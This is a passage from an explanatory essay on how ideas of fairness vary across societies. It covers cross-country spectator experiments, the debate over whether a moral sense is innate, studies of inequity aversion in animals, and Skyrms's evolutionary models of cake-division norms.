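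Children's dislike of having less than somebody else was universal, but it is weaker evidence about morality because it might simply come from envy or competitiveness. A child who gives up treats to avoid having more seems to be applying a rule of fairness against their own interests, and whether children did this depended on where they grew up.

### Deciding for other people

Players in these games have their own money at stake, so a low offer might reflect greed instead of an unusual idea of fairness. Impartial spectator experiments remove that motive by having people divide money between two others.

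The largest experiment of this kind covers more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which together hold about 80% of the world's population. In 2018 the polling company Gallup put the choice to representative samples of at least 1,000 people per country. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, describes the experiment. Earlier slides with the same title (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) explain the design.

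Each spectator decided about one real pair of workers recruited online. One worker started with $6 and the other with nothing. The researchers adjusted the amounts for local prices and randomly assigned each spectator one of three versions.

| Version | Who started with the $6 | Possible final earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | The winner of a lottery | $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 and $3 |
| Merit | The more productive worker | The same |
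| Cost | The winner of a lottery | $6 and $0, $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 and $2 |

In the cost version, half of any money that a spectator moves disappears. Comparing it with the luck version shows whether people will accept inequality to avoid waste, and comparing luck with merit shows whether they care how the inequality came about. The researchers score each choice by dividing the gap between the two workers' earnings by their combined earnings, and call the result a Gini coefficient, after the usual measure of inequality in a country. The score is 1 for leaving everything with one worker, 0.5 for partial redistribution and 0 for an equal split.

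*A global geography of justice*, an article about the 2025 paper in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reports the average inequality that spectators left worldwide. It was 0.366 when luck decided who got the money, 0.417 when moving money would lose half of it, and 0.678 when the better worker had earned it. Merit therefore raised inequality by 0.312 and cost by 0.051. The 2020 slides put the effect of merit somewhat lower, at 0.259, and the effect of cost at 0.050. In both sources, the effect of merit is at least five times that of cost.

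### Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians

The researchers use these choices to estimate how common three views of fairness are. Egalitarians accept neither inequality from luck nor inequality from performance. Meritocrats accept inequality from performance but not from luck, and libertarians accept both. Since each spectator saw only one version, nobody can tell which view a particular person holds. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, explain how to estimate the shares for a whole country:

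1. Egalitarians are the percentage who split the money equally even though one worker performed better.
2. Libertarians are the percentage who accept inequality even though a lottery caused it.
3. Meritocrats are the percentage who accept inequality from performance minus the percentage who accept it from luck.

If 70% of a country's spectators leave some inequality in the merit version and 40% do in the luck version, then 30% of the spectators are egalitarian, 40% are libertarian and 30% are meritocratic.

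According to Il Sole 24 Ore, about half of the people in the study were meritocrats, 30% were egalitarians and just under 20% were libertarians. These shares don't fit the newspaper's own averages under the counting method just described. No choice can score more than 1, so an average of 0.366 in the luck version means that at least 36.6% of spectators left some inequality there. They would all count as libertarians, which, with 30% egalitarian, would leave at most about 33% meritocratic. The shares make more sense if a spectator who redistributes only $1.50 from the lottery winner still counts as a meritocrat. Estimates of how common each view is therefore depend a good deal on how researchers classify people who compromise, and the comparisons between countries are safer than any worldwide percentage.

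Most of the variation between countries concerns luck. In the 2020 slides, Norwegians left the least inequality after a lottery, followed by Canadians and the Dutch. The Chinese left the most, followed closely by the Vietnamese and Indians. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance. Learning that the better worker had earned the money changed people's choices least in India and China, and most in Canada, Australia, Portugal and Norway.

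Acceptance of inequality from luck does not divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. Jordan and Egypt were among the five countries that accepted the least, and Ethiopia accepted less than the United Kingdom. Spain and Czechia were in the most accepting third. A country can also reject inequality from luck without having many egalitarians. In a separate study, Almås and colleagues found that Norway and the United States had similar shares of meritocrats and differed mainly in that the United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians.

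### Do the Chinese choices show a different view of fairness?

A spectator who leaves the $6 where it is might think the lottery winner is entitled to it, or might feel that it isn't their place to take money from one stranger and give it to another. The 60-country experiment can't separate these reasons because both lead to the same choice.

Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) suspected that people in China are more reluctant to make an active choice when real money is at stake. They ran a spectator experiment with students at elite universities in China and France, varying how unequal the starting split was. The Chinese students left the split alone more often than the French students, whether it was very unequal or fairly equal. Someone who liked inequality should have wanted to change the fairly equal split. The result therefore supports a reluctance to interfere, but it doesn't rule out a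 libertarian view, because a libertarian would also leave both splits alone.

How experimenters present the options can also change the results a lot. In another spectator experiment, making "no redistribution" a more prominent option raised the share of people who chose it from 12.3% to 38.0% and the average Gini coefficient from 0.42 to 0.56. If people in some countries are more inclined to leave things as they find them, part of the difference between countries could come from how people respond to the presentation.

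Urban (2025), in *Inequality acceptance in China*, describes a survey that compared views in China with those in the United States and Germany. When asked directly, Chinese respondents said inequality was much fairer when it came from effort or ability than when it came from chance, and on this measure their views resembled American ones. People may give the answers they think are respectable, so the survey doesn't refute the experiment, but it does make it harder to believe that people in China see no moral difference between earning money and winning it.

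People in different societies may also understand luck differently. Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists behind the 60-country study, points out in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning. A spectator who thinks so may not regard a lottery result as arbitrary, and could leave the money with the winner while agreeing with a Norwegian that arbitrary gains are unfair. The two would disagree about how the world works, and only indirectly about fairness.

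### Do most people agree after all?

*Great Plains, Few Peaks* (Bechert and Osberg, 2026) challenges the practice of comparing national averages. It uses a 2019 survey that asked 51,582 people in 34 countries what people in various jobs should earn. Bechert and Osberg divided each person's answer for the chairman of a large national company by their answer for an unskilled factory worker. On average across the countries, the median respondent thought the fair ratio was about 5 to 1. The median chief executive of a publicly traded American company earned about 372 times as much as the median production worker in manufacturing in 2024.

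Bechert and Osberg then found that only 4.9% of the variation in people's answers lies between countries. The other 95.1% is between people in the same country, and most of that comes from the fifth of each country's respondents who favour the largest gaps. They conclude that almost every country has an egalitarian majority with similar views, and that national averages differ mainly because the inegalitarian minorities differ.

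This is a useful correction to talk of "Norwegian" or "American" values, but the 4.9% probably overstates how much countries agree. Bechert and Osberg's measure of variation squares the distance from the average, so a few people who think a chairman should earn hundreds of times as much as a worker count for far more than thousands who say 4 or 6 times as much. Those extreme answers add mostly to the variation within countries. Bechert and Osberg acknowledge that the median answers also differ somewhat between countries.

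They also use "egalitarian" more loosely than Almås and colleagues do. Someone who thinks a chairman should earn five times as much as a worker does not want equal shares, and would count as a meritocrat or a libertarian in the spectator experiment. A 5 to 1 split between two people has a Gini coefficient of 0.67, close to the 0.678 that spectators left on average when one worker had performed better. The match may be a coincidence, but the two studies don't contradict each other. The survey was about how large the pay gap between jobs should be, and respondents could give the same answers while holding almost any view about lottery winnings, the issue that most divided the spectators.

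### What causes the differences?

Richer countries tend to have a larger share of meritocrats. Across the 60 countries, the correlation between that share and the logarithm of national income per person is 0.619 (standard error 0.103). People in more unequal societies also left more inequality in the spectator experiment, and Almås and colleagues find the same pattern when they compare regions. South Africans, for example, live with very high inequality and redistributed little.

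These findings don't establish what causes what. People who live under institutions that reward performance may come to think such rewards fair, partly because it is comforting to believe the world is just. Or people who already think so may vote for those institutions, which might then make the country richer. A third factor, such as religion or a long history of trade, might be responsible for both. The researchers say they can't tell which explanation is right.

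China and Norway differ in so many ways that comparing their adults can't isolate a cause. Alexander Cappelen, Ranveig Falch, Zhongjing Huang and Tungodden tried to get closer to one by studying how adults treat children, on the theory that children learn their ideas of fairness from what adults do. In their experiment, reported in *Acceptance of inequality between children*, two children did the same task and only one received a reward. An adult in Shanghai or Norway then decided whether to redistribute the money. The researchers varied whether the children were five, nine, thirteen or seventeen, and whether luck or merit had decided the reward.

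Adults in Shanghai left twice as much inequality between children's earnings as adults in Norway did. Urban (2025), in *Fair or Unfair?*, reports that 19% of the Shanghai adults equalised the earnings completely, compared with 62% of the Norwegians. Adults in both places accepted more inequality between older children, and more when it came from merit rather than luck, though merit made a bigger difference in Norway. Gu, Hauser and Zhu (2025), in *A Comment on "Acceptance of Inequality between Children"*, repeated the analysis and found a minor coding error that left the main results unchanged. The findings also held when they redefined the main outcome and some of the other variables.

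Adults made all the choices in this study, and the five-year-olds only received money. The study therefore can't show whether or when children in Shanghai start to think differently from children in Norway. Yet in Science Norway's article, Tungodden says that Chinese five-year-olds accept almost as much inequality from luck as Chinese adults do, and that people's views "start on day one".

It does show one way children could learn. Urban reports that adults in both Shanghai and Norway agreed that children need to learn that life isn't always fair, but that the conviction was stronger in Shanghai. Adults who held it more strongly left more inequality between the children. This could help to explain the gap between the two places, but it is only a correlation. People who are already comfortable leaving a five-year-old with nothing might hold the opinion because it justifies their choice. The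 results for age and for luck versus merit are causal because the researchers assigned these at random, but they couldn't randomly assign where people grew up.

Children's views of fairness change a lot with age, even within a single society. Almås and colleagues report from their earlier research that most Norwegian fifth-graders are egalitarian, while from seventh grade onward the most common view is meritocratic. They list several possible causes: children's brains mature, children absorb the surrounding culture, and schools begin to reward performance. Views also vary with family background, which may help shape them. Fifteen-year-olds whose parents were in the bottom fifth for both income and education were more often egalitarian than their classmates, but just as generous when their own money was at stake.

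The best evidence that upbringing can change fairness views comes from a randomised trial in the United States that also involved Cappelen. Researchers randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds to a full-time preschool, a programme that taught parents to teach their children at home, or a control group. More than two years after the trial's programmes ended, the children who had gone to preschool were more egalitarian than those in the control group. Differences between families could explain why Swedish toddlers who attended preschool reacted more strongly to unequal shares, but they can't explain this result, because assignment was random.

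The preschool trial shows that a year or so of experience can change children's views of fairness. It doesn't show that experience explains why countries differ. Testing that would require knowing how much preschools, schools and families vary between countries and how much each matters. The direction of the effect also seems to depend on the kind of experience. In a trial in Kenya, researchers found some evidence that doing better at school made young women more meritocratic. In a laboratory study, people who had lost a tournament redistributed more money to others who lost.

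Experiences shared by a whole population are harder to study, but the division of Germany comes close to an experiment. Germans lived in one country until 1945, and then the East spent more than four decades under a communist government while the West had a market economy. In 2007, the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln reported that after reunification, East Germans supported state intervention and redistribution more than West Germans did, even after adjusting for East Germans being poorer and having more to gain. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. It was also shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

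East Germany's political system seems to have shaped what people want, with effects that outlasted the system. The comparison between East and West Germans is stronger evidence than a correlation across countries but weaker than a randomised trial, because millions of people had left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed may have been more sympathetic to redistribution to begin with. The questions were also about what the state should do, and people's answers depend on their trust in government and their beliefs about the economy as well as on what they think is fair.

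The German result also complicates a popular explanation of the Chinese one. Tungodden suggests that living under a communist system may have made people in China more accepting of inequality, though he stresses that this is speculation. In East Germany, communism seems to have had the opposite effect, so communism alone can't explain both results. Perhaps the two kinds of communism affected people's views differently, or China's market reforms mattered more than its ruling party.

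### What stayed the same

In all 15 populations studied by Henrich and colleagues, players gave away at least a fifth of the money on average, even to an anonymous stranger who had no power to refuse it. The most generous population's average offer was close to half in each of the three games and never exceeded 51%, though the rules allowed players to give more. This suggests that half is a common reference point for people whose only claim on the money is having been picked for the game, although the Lamalera of Indonesia offered an average of about 58% in the ultimatum game in the same team's earlier experiments. Babies in several Western experiments also seemed to expect an equal division.

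Children in all seven societies came to refuse a share smaller than their partner's. Worldwide, people accepted more inequality when it came from performance than when it came from a lottery, although the difference was small in China and India. All three views of fairness have substantial support in many countries, so a meritocrat in Norway will disagree with many other Norwegians.

These regularities don't have to be innate. Every society needs to get people to work, and rewarding effort helps, so people in many places could arrive at that rule separately. An even split is also the easiest division to agree on when people know nothing about each other. But the regularities do rule out the idea that societies can teach any view of fairness with equal ease, unless the societies in these studies cover a much narrower range than is possible. Although Henrich and colleagues worked hard to widen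 that range, even the foragers they studied understood the use of money.

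## Is there an inborn sense of fairness, or do children learn it with general abilities?

Moral nativists would attribute the fairness judgments that people share across societies to an inborn, specifically moral faculty. Their opponents think people share these judgments because children everywhere have the same general abilities, such as spotting patterns and learning from praise and blame, and grow up among people with similar problems to solve.

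The best-known nativist argument runs like this:

1. Children make fairness judgments with a definite structure at an early age.
2. Children from very different homes end up with much the same structure.
3. What they see and hear is too little for general learning to pick out that structure from all the others that would fit.
4. So children must start with something that limits the possibilities, and it must be specific to morality.

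This is an argument from the poverty of the stimulus, a form of argument the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous. He argued that children have inborn knowledge of grammar because they hear only a limited and messy sample of sentences, yet still master rules that nobody states to them.

### The comparison with language

The philosopher Susan Dwyer argues that morality is innate because children learn to tell moral rules from conventions without being taught the difference. Psychologists test for this distinction by asking whether an act would still be wrong if the authorities allowed it. Most people think kicking a stranger would be, but wearing pyjamas to the office would be fine. Jesse Prinz sets out Dwyer's reasoning in *Is Morality Innate?* before arguing against it. On her account, children start to draw the distinction between the ages of two and three. Parents don't explain it, they punish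 breaches of both kinds of rule, and they bring up children in very different ways, yet children all over the world seem to learn it.

Whether children are taught enough to explain their moral knowledge depends on how much they know. John Mikhail's *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* answers Chandra Sripada, who Mikhail thinks treats moral learning as picking up simple commands like "share your toys", which parents give often. Mikhail argues that even young children's moral competence resembles a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and agency. The toddlers who expected a reward only for the woman who had tidied up, and only when the experimenter could see who had done it, seem to support this, since parents don't tell toddlers to reward people according to the available evidence of their work.

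Still, a complicated description of what children can do doesn't show that they have complicated rules in their heads. A physicist can use differential equations to describe how a child catches a ball, even though the child doesn't know those equations.

Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) gives the approach its name and describes moral knowledge with concepts from linguistics. The biologist Marc Hauser suggested something similar in a short piece for Edge, *A universal grammar of mental life* (2006): people have a few abstract rules and a learning mechanism that narrows the possible moral systems to a limited set.

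This idea is modeled on Chomsky's principles and parameters theory in linguistics. In that theory, universal grammar allows prepositions to come before or after their nouns, and a child sets the order by listening. English speakers say "in Tokyo", while Japanese speakers say the equivalent of "Tokyo in". That setting also helps determine the order of verbs and objects, so a child learns a lot of grammar from a few sentences.

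A fairness parameter might be a variable in a principle that everyone has, such as "give equal shares to the members of group G, unless they differ in D". Society would set G, which could be the household, the clan or all of humanity, and D, which could be work, need, age or rank. A Norwegian and a Samburu herder would then share the principle but have different settings for G and D.

Prinz objects that there are too many settings. He contrasts them with those of the blue-headed wrasse, a fish whose largest female turns male when the male leader of a harem dies. The fish has two settings, and its circumstances determine which one applies, but there are countless ways of arranging a hierarchy or deciding who deserves what. People in the same country also don't share a setting for fairness the way speakers of a language agree about where prepositions go. Every country in the 60-country spectator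 experiment contained people who disagreed about luck and merit. Even one person may split a pie equally but pay workers by output. Nativists could reply that the switches have a different setting for each kind of situation, but then children would have to learn so many settings that the switches would save them little work.

### Prepared to learn some virtues

Haidt and Joseph (2004) propose a more modest nativism in *Intuitive ethics*. They compare morality to fear. Few fears are inborn, but people learn to fear snakes much more easily than flowers, or even knives, because evolution prepared them to. Similarly, people might be born ready to feel flashes of approval or disapproval at certain social events, and each culture might build its own virtues from these feelings.

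Haidt and Joseph looked for these events by listing those mentioned in five earlier works, two on human universals, two on cultural variation and one on other primates. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five, and Haidt and Joseph added purity from other research. In their theory, reciprocity evolved to handle cheating and cooperation in joint ventures and food sharing, but marital infidelity and broken vending machines now trigger it too. Hierarchy evolved to help animals get along in groups where some can dominate others.

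Egalitarian norms aren't the only ones with an inborn foundation. A society that serves its elders first builds on a readiness to respect rank, just as one that splits everything evenly may build on a dislike of cheats. Norms without such a foundation are harder to teach. Haidt and Joseph doubt, for example, that parents could easily teach children to defer to people smaller, younger or weaker than themselves.

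Their survey is a sensible way to find candidates, but it doesn't test preparedness. To do that, researchers would have to show that children learn some norms faster than others from the same amount of teaching. Prinz also points out that every emotion on the list has uses outside morality. People get angry at anything that frustrates them, so a society could create a domain of fairness by teaching children to direct ordinary anger at cheats.

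The theory later became known as moral foundations theory. In 2023, Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues revised its questionnaire using data from 25 populations and split the fairness foundation in two. Equality includes the view that everyone should have the same amount of money, and proportionality includes the view that harder workers should end up with more. The split makes sense, since people who care a lot about one often care little about the other. But it is based on adults' answers, which would also fall into two groups if people had learned two separate norms.

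### How much do children have to go on?

Prinz thinks that children get much more instruction than Dwyer allows. Parents use force and appeal to rights when a child hurts somebody, but reason about social order when a child breaks a convention. Researchers have observed this with three-year-olds, and there is evidence of it in Japan and India. Other children also teach the difference by teasing a child who wears pyjamas to school and hitting one who starts fights. Prinz challenges nativists to find a moral inference that children reliably make despite too little instruction, and says he knows of none. The tidying experiment might be a candidate, but that depends on how often toddlers see adults withhold a treat from somebody who didn't help.

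Depriving a child of moral guidance would be unethical, but Prinz discusses a boy who apparently grew up without it. Victor emerged from a French forest in 1799, aged about twelve, and a physician called Itard took charge of him. After Victor had done two hours of good work, Itard tested his sense of justice by scattering his books and dragging him towards the dark closet that had served as his prison. Victor usually accepted punishment, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard called this "incontestable proof" of a feeling of justice. Prinz is less convinced, because Itard had spent a long time punishing Victor for stealing and may have taught him the idea. Victor was also prone to tantrums, and even rats can react violently when they expect a reward and are punished instead.

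The philosopher Shaun Nichols has shown how a child could learn a rule from examples without anyone saying what it forbids. His book *Rational Rules* (2021) relies on a statistical idea called the size principle, which says that when several rules fit the evidence, each example gives the most support to the rule that allows the fewest possibilities. Suppose a hidden die has either four sides or ten, and someone calls out the rolls 3, 1, 2, 4, 2, 3. A ten-sided die could produce them, but six rolls without a number above four would be a suspicious coincidence.

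Here is how the principle could work for fairness, with invented numbers. A child watches an aunt divide four sweets between two cousins, and wonders whether she is following a rule of equal shares or just doing as she likes. Without a rule, she could give the first cousin 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 sweets. If she chose at random, an equal split would have a probability of 1/5, whereas under the rule its probability is 1. So each equal split multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by five. Suppose the child starts out thinking that the rule is ten times less likely than no rule:

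| Equal splits seen | Odds for the rule | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 12.5 to 1 | 93% |

Nobody has scolded anyone or mentioned fairness. If the cousins always do the same amount of work, the child can't tell "equal shares" from "shares according to work". But if one afternoon a single cousin does all the chores and gets all four sweets, that is strong evidence for the second rule. Nichols uses similar reasoning to explain why people take most moral rules to forbid doing something, rather than to require everyone to prevent it. Nearly all the violations that children hear about involve somebody doing what the rule forbids.

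This weakens the claim that children have too little evidence to learn from, but it doesn't refute nativism. The child must start with a list of possible rules that includes "equal shares" and excludes absurd ones such as "equal shares on days when the aunt wears a hat". Nativists can say that whatever keeps the list short is inborn. They may be right, but it needn't be specific to morality. A general preference for simple explanations would exclude such rules, and it would also help children reason about dice and learn the meanings of words.

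### Early doesn't mean inborn

In *Is morality a gadget?*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) criticizes psychologists for treating early appearance as evidence of innateness, although babies learn very fast. Even a half-hour-old baby who cries when another baby cries could have learned to link the sound of crying with its own distress. Newborns cry more at recordings of themselves than at recordings of other newborns, which would be strange if the crying were inborn sympathy. A gadget, for Heyes, is a mental skill that people learn from others, as they learn to read, instead of inheriting it genetically. She doesn't claim to have shown that morality is a gadget, and says that so far she has failed to find out.

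Heyes distinguishes learning *about* other people from learning *from* them. Children can learn about faces by looking at people who are bad at recognising faces, but they can learn to read aloud only from somebody who can read. Moral learning is of the second kind when adults who hold a norm react to what a child does. A father's annoyance when his daughter hoards her toys punishes her even if he doesn't intend to teach her anything. Heyes argues that the effect could last after he leaves the room, since rats and pigeons keep doing what once earned them a reward long after the rewards stop, especially if the rewards were irregular. She admits that a habit of sharing toys is not yet a general norm of sharing.

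Adults can pass on quite subtle ideas in this way. In a study by Lisa Chalik and Marjorie Rhodes that Heyes describes, parents talked through a picture book with their four-year-olds. The parents were equally likely to say that people should help their own group and that they should help outsiders, but they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why people should help their own group. Heyes thinks the parents were probably unaware that they did this.

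Her test for innateness is whether a competence varies with people's genes and not with their experience. Nobody has shown this for fairness judgments. She also warns against the bias of assuming that children learn everything.

### Is the structure uniform, and is it moral?

Even if every society had the same fairness rule, Prinz would ask whether people could have reached it without inborn help, and whether the mental mechanisms behind it were specific to morality. People have good reasons to share valuable things, because sharing wins friends, prevents theft and works as insurance. Societies that depend on trade or on hunting large game also have reason to encourage sharing. The Machiguenga of Peru, whose families farm small plots by themselves, most often offered a stranger only 15% in the ultimatum game.

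Some of Prinz's examples are weaker. He cites a description of the Sirionó of Bolivia as hoarding food and hiding it from their own families. But epidemics had killed most of the Sirionó not long before, so their behavior isn't a good guide to what a working society teaches.

Prinz concedes that humans may have inborn social tendencies, including a tendency to reciprocate. He doesn't count these as moral until people feel guilty about their own breaches and angry about breaches that don't affect them. In his view, children come to respond this way through ordinary emotions, punishment and the ability to imagine being somebody else. So a dislike of getting less than others could be innate even if moral nativism is false.

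The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think they have found a specifically social mental mechanism for detecting cheats. When people are asked to test the claim "if a woman eats salad, then she drinks diet soda", they often forget to check the women who aren't drinking diet soda. But they easily spot who is breaking the rule "if you watch TV, your room has to be clean". If Cosmides and Tooby are right, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, moral judgment must have at least an innate core.

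Prinz objects that checking whether a claim is true and looking for rule-breakers are different tasks. People also do just as well with rules about precautions, such as unloading any guns in the house, as with rules about cheating. A man with brain damage could handle rules about precautions but not rules about cheating, which looks like better evidence for a separate mechanism. However, his injuries were extensive, and he had trouble with social understanding generally.

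### A child who sees only unequal shares

The theories are easier to tell apart if we ask what would happen to a girl in a society like the one Yancy imagined, where men and boys always get twice as much as women and girls.

| View | What the girl should come to think | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn rule of equal shares | The double shares are unfair, even if she goes along with them | Young children there see nothing wrong when two other people get unequal shares |
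| Inborn principle with parameters | Sex is a difference that matters, after a few examples, and it matters for goods she has never seen anyone divide | She has to learn the rule separately for each kind of good |
| Prepared learning (Haidt and Joseph) | Double shares are right, and she learns this faster if adults present them as respect for rank | Children learn pointless rankings just as quickly |
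| Emotional learning (Prinz) | Taking more is shameful, if adults punish it, though she may still want more | She gets angry on behalf of other girls without any experience that could have taught her to |
| Cultural inheritance (Heyes) | Whatever the adults around her really feel, including any resentment her mother lets slip | Her judgments are the same whatever those adults feel |
| Statistical inference (Nichols) | Men get double of the things she has seen people divide | Her judgments don't follow the examples she has seen |

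The most informative test would be to ask her about shares between two strangers.

The results for Samburu babies and Chinese five-year-olds are evidence mainly against an inborn rule of equal shares that teaching can't change. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* reports that adults can also acquire a dislike of unequal shares, including shares that favour them, by learning somebody else's preferences. These findings fit the other five views about equally well. Researchers could better distinguish those views by teaching children made-up rankings, some based on strength and some arbitrary, and then asking about a new kind of good.

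### Cucumbers and grapes

If other animals object to unfair shares, human culture could hardly be the whole explanation for our sense of fairness. In *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys object when a neighbour gets better food. The monkeys swapped small stones for food, and five females completed all the tests. When both monkeys in a pair got cucumber, they completed more than 95% of swaps. When the neighbour got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, refusals rose sharply, and they rose further when the neighbour got the grape without swapping a stone. Some monkeys threw the cucumber or the stone out of the test chamber.

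But the monkeys also refused cucumber more often when there was no neighbour and grapes piled up in the empty space. Perhaps cucumber had become less appealing next to grapes, and the monkeys weren't comparing themselves with anybody. In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh had found that monkeys turn down lettuce after seeing a banana. Brosnan and de Waal replied that refusals increased over a session when a neighbour was eating the grapes and decreased when the grapes were only piling up. Prinz answers that monkeys lose interest in a heap of grapes but not in another monkey eating them.

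It's also unclear what a monkey would achieve by refusing food. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game removes the inequality. A monkey that throws away its cucumber increases the inequality, because its neighbour keeps the grape.

Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, obtained the original data from 23 of the 30 eligible studies that used this kind of task, covering 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. They tested whether animals refuse because a partner is doing better or because they have seen better food. The table converts their results into odds, where 1 means no difference.

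| Comparison | Odds of refusing, with 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 1.29 (0.97 to 1.72) | 0.09 |
| Better food on show, against none on show | 1.67 (1.11 to 2.60) | 0.03 |
| Partner treated better, against better food merely on show | 1.00 (0.68 to 1.41) | 0.99 |

The animals refused more often when they could see something better, but whether another animal got it made no detectable difference. Ritov and colleagues also found no effect of inequality when they analysed chimpanzees and capuchins separately. The intervals are still wide enough to include a modest effect. The analysis also left out other kinds of experiment, including all the studies of dogs, which have often reported a dislike of inequality.

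*Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence on the other side. It combines a new token experiment with an earlier one, for a total of nine bonobos. The odds of a bonobo completing an exchange were about three times higher when its partner got the same food than when the partner got something better. Six bonobos were then tested with either a person or a machine handing out the food. In an earlier version of this test, chimpanzees had refused more often when a person handed out the food, as if they were disappointed in the person. The bonobos refused most often when a machine gave a partner the better food, which fits a dislike of inequality. But they didn't react this way when a person did the same, and Radovanović and colleagues have no good explanation for the difference. It could easily be chance, since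 each distributor was tested with three bonobos.

Even a clear result would show only that animals dislike getting less themselves. Haidt and Joseph say that chimpanzees react mostly when they are the ones harmed, and that anger about what one person does to another is the hallmark of human morality. Prinz, who disagrees with them about nearly everything else, says much the same. If only humans care how others are treated, that concern could have evolved after our ancestors split from those of the other apes, perhaps because humans depended so heavily on cooperation. Every human society could also teach it, and the experiments with monkeys can't distinguish between these explanations.

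## Why do groups settle on equal or unequal division?

If children learn much of their sense of fairness from adults, we still need to explain why the adults have the norms they do. Many societies divide things equally when nothing distinguishes the people involved, and many also give men more than women, or one caste more than another. Game theorists have tried to explain both kinds of norm by asking which would last if people kept copying whatever worked.

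### Dividing a cake with strangers

The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed the best-known model of this kind in his book *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Two people have to divide a cake that neither of them baked. Each demands a third, a half or two thirds without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both people get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

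| Own demand | Partner demands 1/3 | Partner demands 1/2 | Partner demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (modest) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 (fair) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 (greedy) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Demands of a half each add up to the whole cake, and so do demands of a third and two thirds. Each pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither person could do better by changing only their own demand. So rationality alone doesn't determine which pair people choose.

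Skyrms instead imagines a large population whose members meet at random, with successful demands spreading over time. The replicator equation describes how they spread. A demand's share of the population in the next generation is its present share, multiplied by the average payoff of the people who make it and divided by the average payoff of everyone. In symbols:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ × uᵢ / ū

Here pᵢ is the share of people who make demand i, pᵢ′ is that share in the next generation, uᵢ is their average payoff and ū is the whole population's average payoff. Biologists devised the equation for organisms that reproduce, but it also describes people who copy each other's demands in proportion to how successful those demands are.

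Suppose a third of the population starts with each demand. Modest and fair players both average 1/3, while greedy players average only 2/9 because they get nothing in two thirds of their meetings. The overall average is 8/27. In the next generation, 37.5% of players are modest, 37.5% are fair and 25% are greedy. With fewer greedy players, the fair players now do better than the modest ones. Two generations later about half the population demands half, and eventually everyone does.

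### Two places where the population can stop

If everyone demands half, everyone gets half. A lone newcomer who demands a third gets only a third, and one who demands two thirds gets nothing. Both do worse than the others, so no one copies them and equal division is stable.

But the population can also settle into an even mix of modest players, who demand 1/3 of the cake, and greedy players, who demand 2/3. Modest players always get their 1/3. Greedy players get 2/3 half the time and nothing otherwise, so they also average 1/3. If greedy players become more common, they meet each other more often and their average falls, which pushes the mix back to even. A lone newcomer who demands half succeeds only against modest players and averages 1/4, less than everyone else. This outcome wastes a third of the cake on average, yet no player can do better by changing only their own demand.

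A large enough group of newcomers who demand half could break up an unequal division. Suppose they make up a share y of the population, and the modest and the greedy each make up (1 − y)/2. Newcomers then get (1 + y)/4 on average, which is more than the 1/3 that modest players get only if y is greater than 1/3.

| Share demanding half | Their average | Modest average | Greedy average |
|---|---|---|---|
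| Almost none | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10% | 0.275 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| One third | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The newcomers can take over starting from less than a third of the population. Even a few of them reduce what greedy people earn, so the greedy become rarer, which helps the newcomers. Under the replicator equation, newcomers take over if they start at 20% and die out if they start at 15%, with the tipping point at about 18%.

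Whether a population avoids the wasteful mix depends on where it starts. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, simulated a version in which people divide ten dimes and can demand any whole number of them. Out of 100,000 random starting points, 62,209 led to everyone demanding five. Another 27,469 led to a mix of people demanding four and people demanding six, and nearly all the rest led to more lopsided mixes. With larger or smaller coins, between 57% and 63% of starting points led to equal division.

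Random experiments could in principle move a population out of a bad mix, because sooner or later enough people will try demanding half at the same time. The economist Peyton Young proved that if experiments are rare enough, the population spends nearly all its time at equal division in the very long run. But the change can take an extremely long time. In a population of 10,000 with the four-six mix, 1,334 of the 3,333 people demanding six dimes would have to switch to five at the same time.

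### Dividing it with neighbours

This result depends heavily on the assumption that people meet at random. Suppose instead that a fraction e of meetings match people who make the same demand, and the rest are random. Greedy people do worse, because they get nothing from each other, while fair people always succeed with their own kind. In the mix of modest and greedy players, a small group of fair newcomers now averages 1/4 + e/2. That exceeds the 1/3 that the existing players average when e is greater than 1/6, so the wasteful mix is no longer stable if more than about 17% of meetings are matched in this way.

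People who live near each other and copy each other often end up meeting their own type. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 simulated people on a square grid, where each played the ten-dime game with their eight neighbours and then copied the most successful one. They also tried a gentler copying rule, and versions in which each person played with eight new strangers every time.

| Partners | How people copy | Trials that end in equal division |
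|---|---|---|
| Random strangers | Replicator equation | 62.2% |
| Eight new strangers each generation | The most successful | 68.3% |
| Eight new strangers each generation | In proportion to success | 69.6% |
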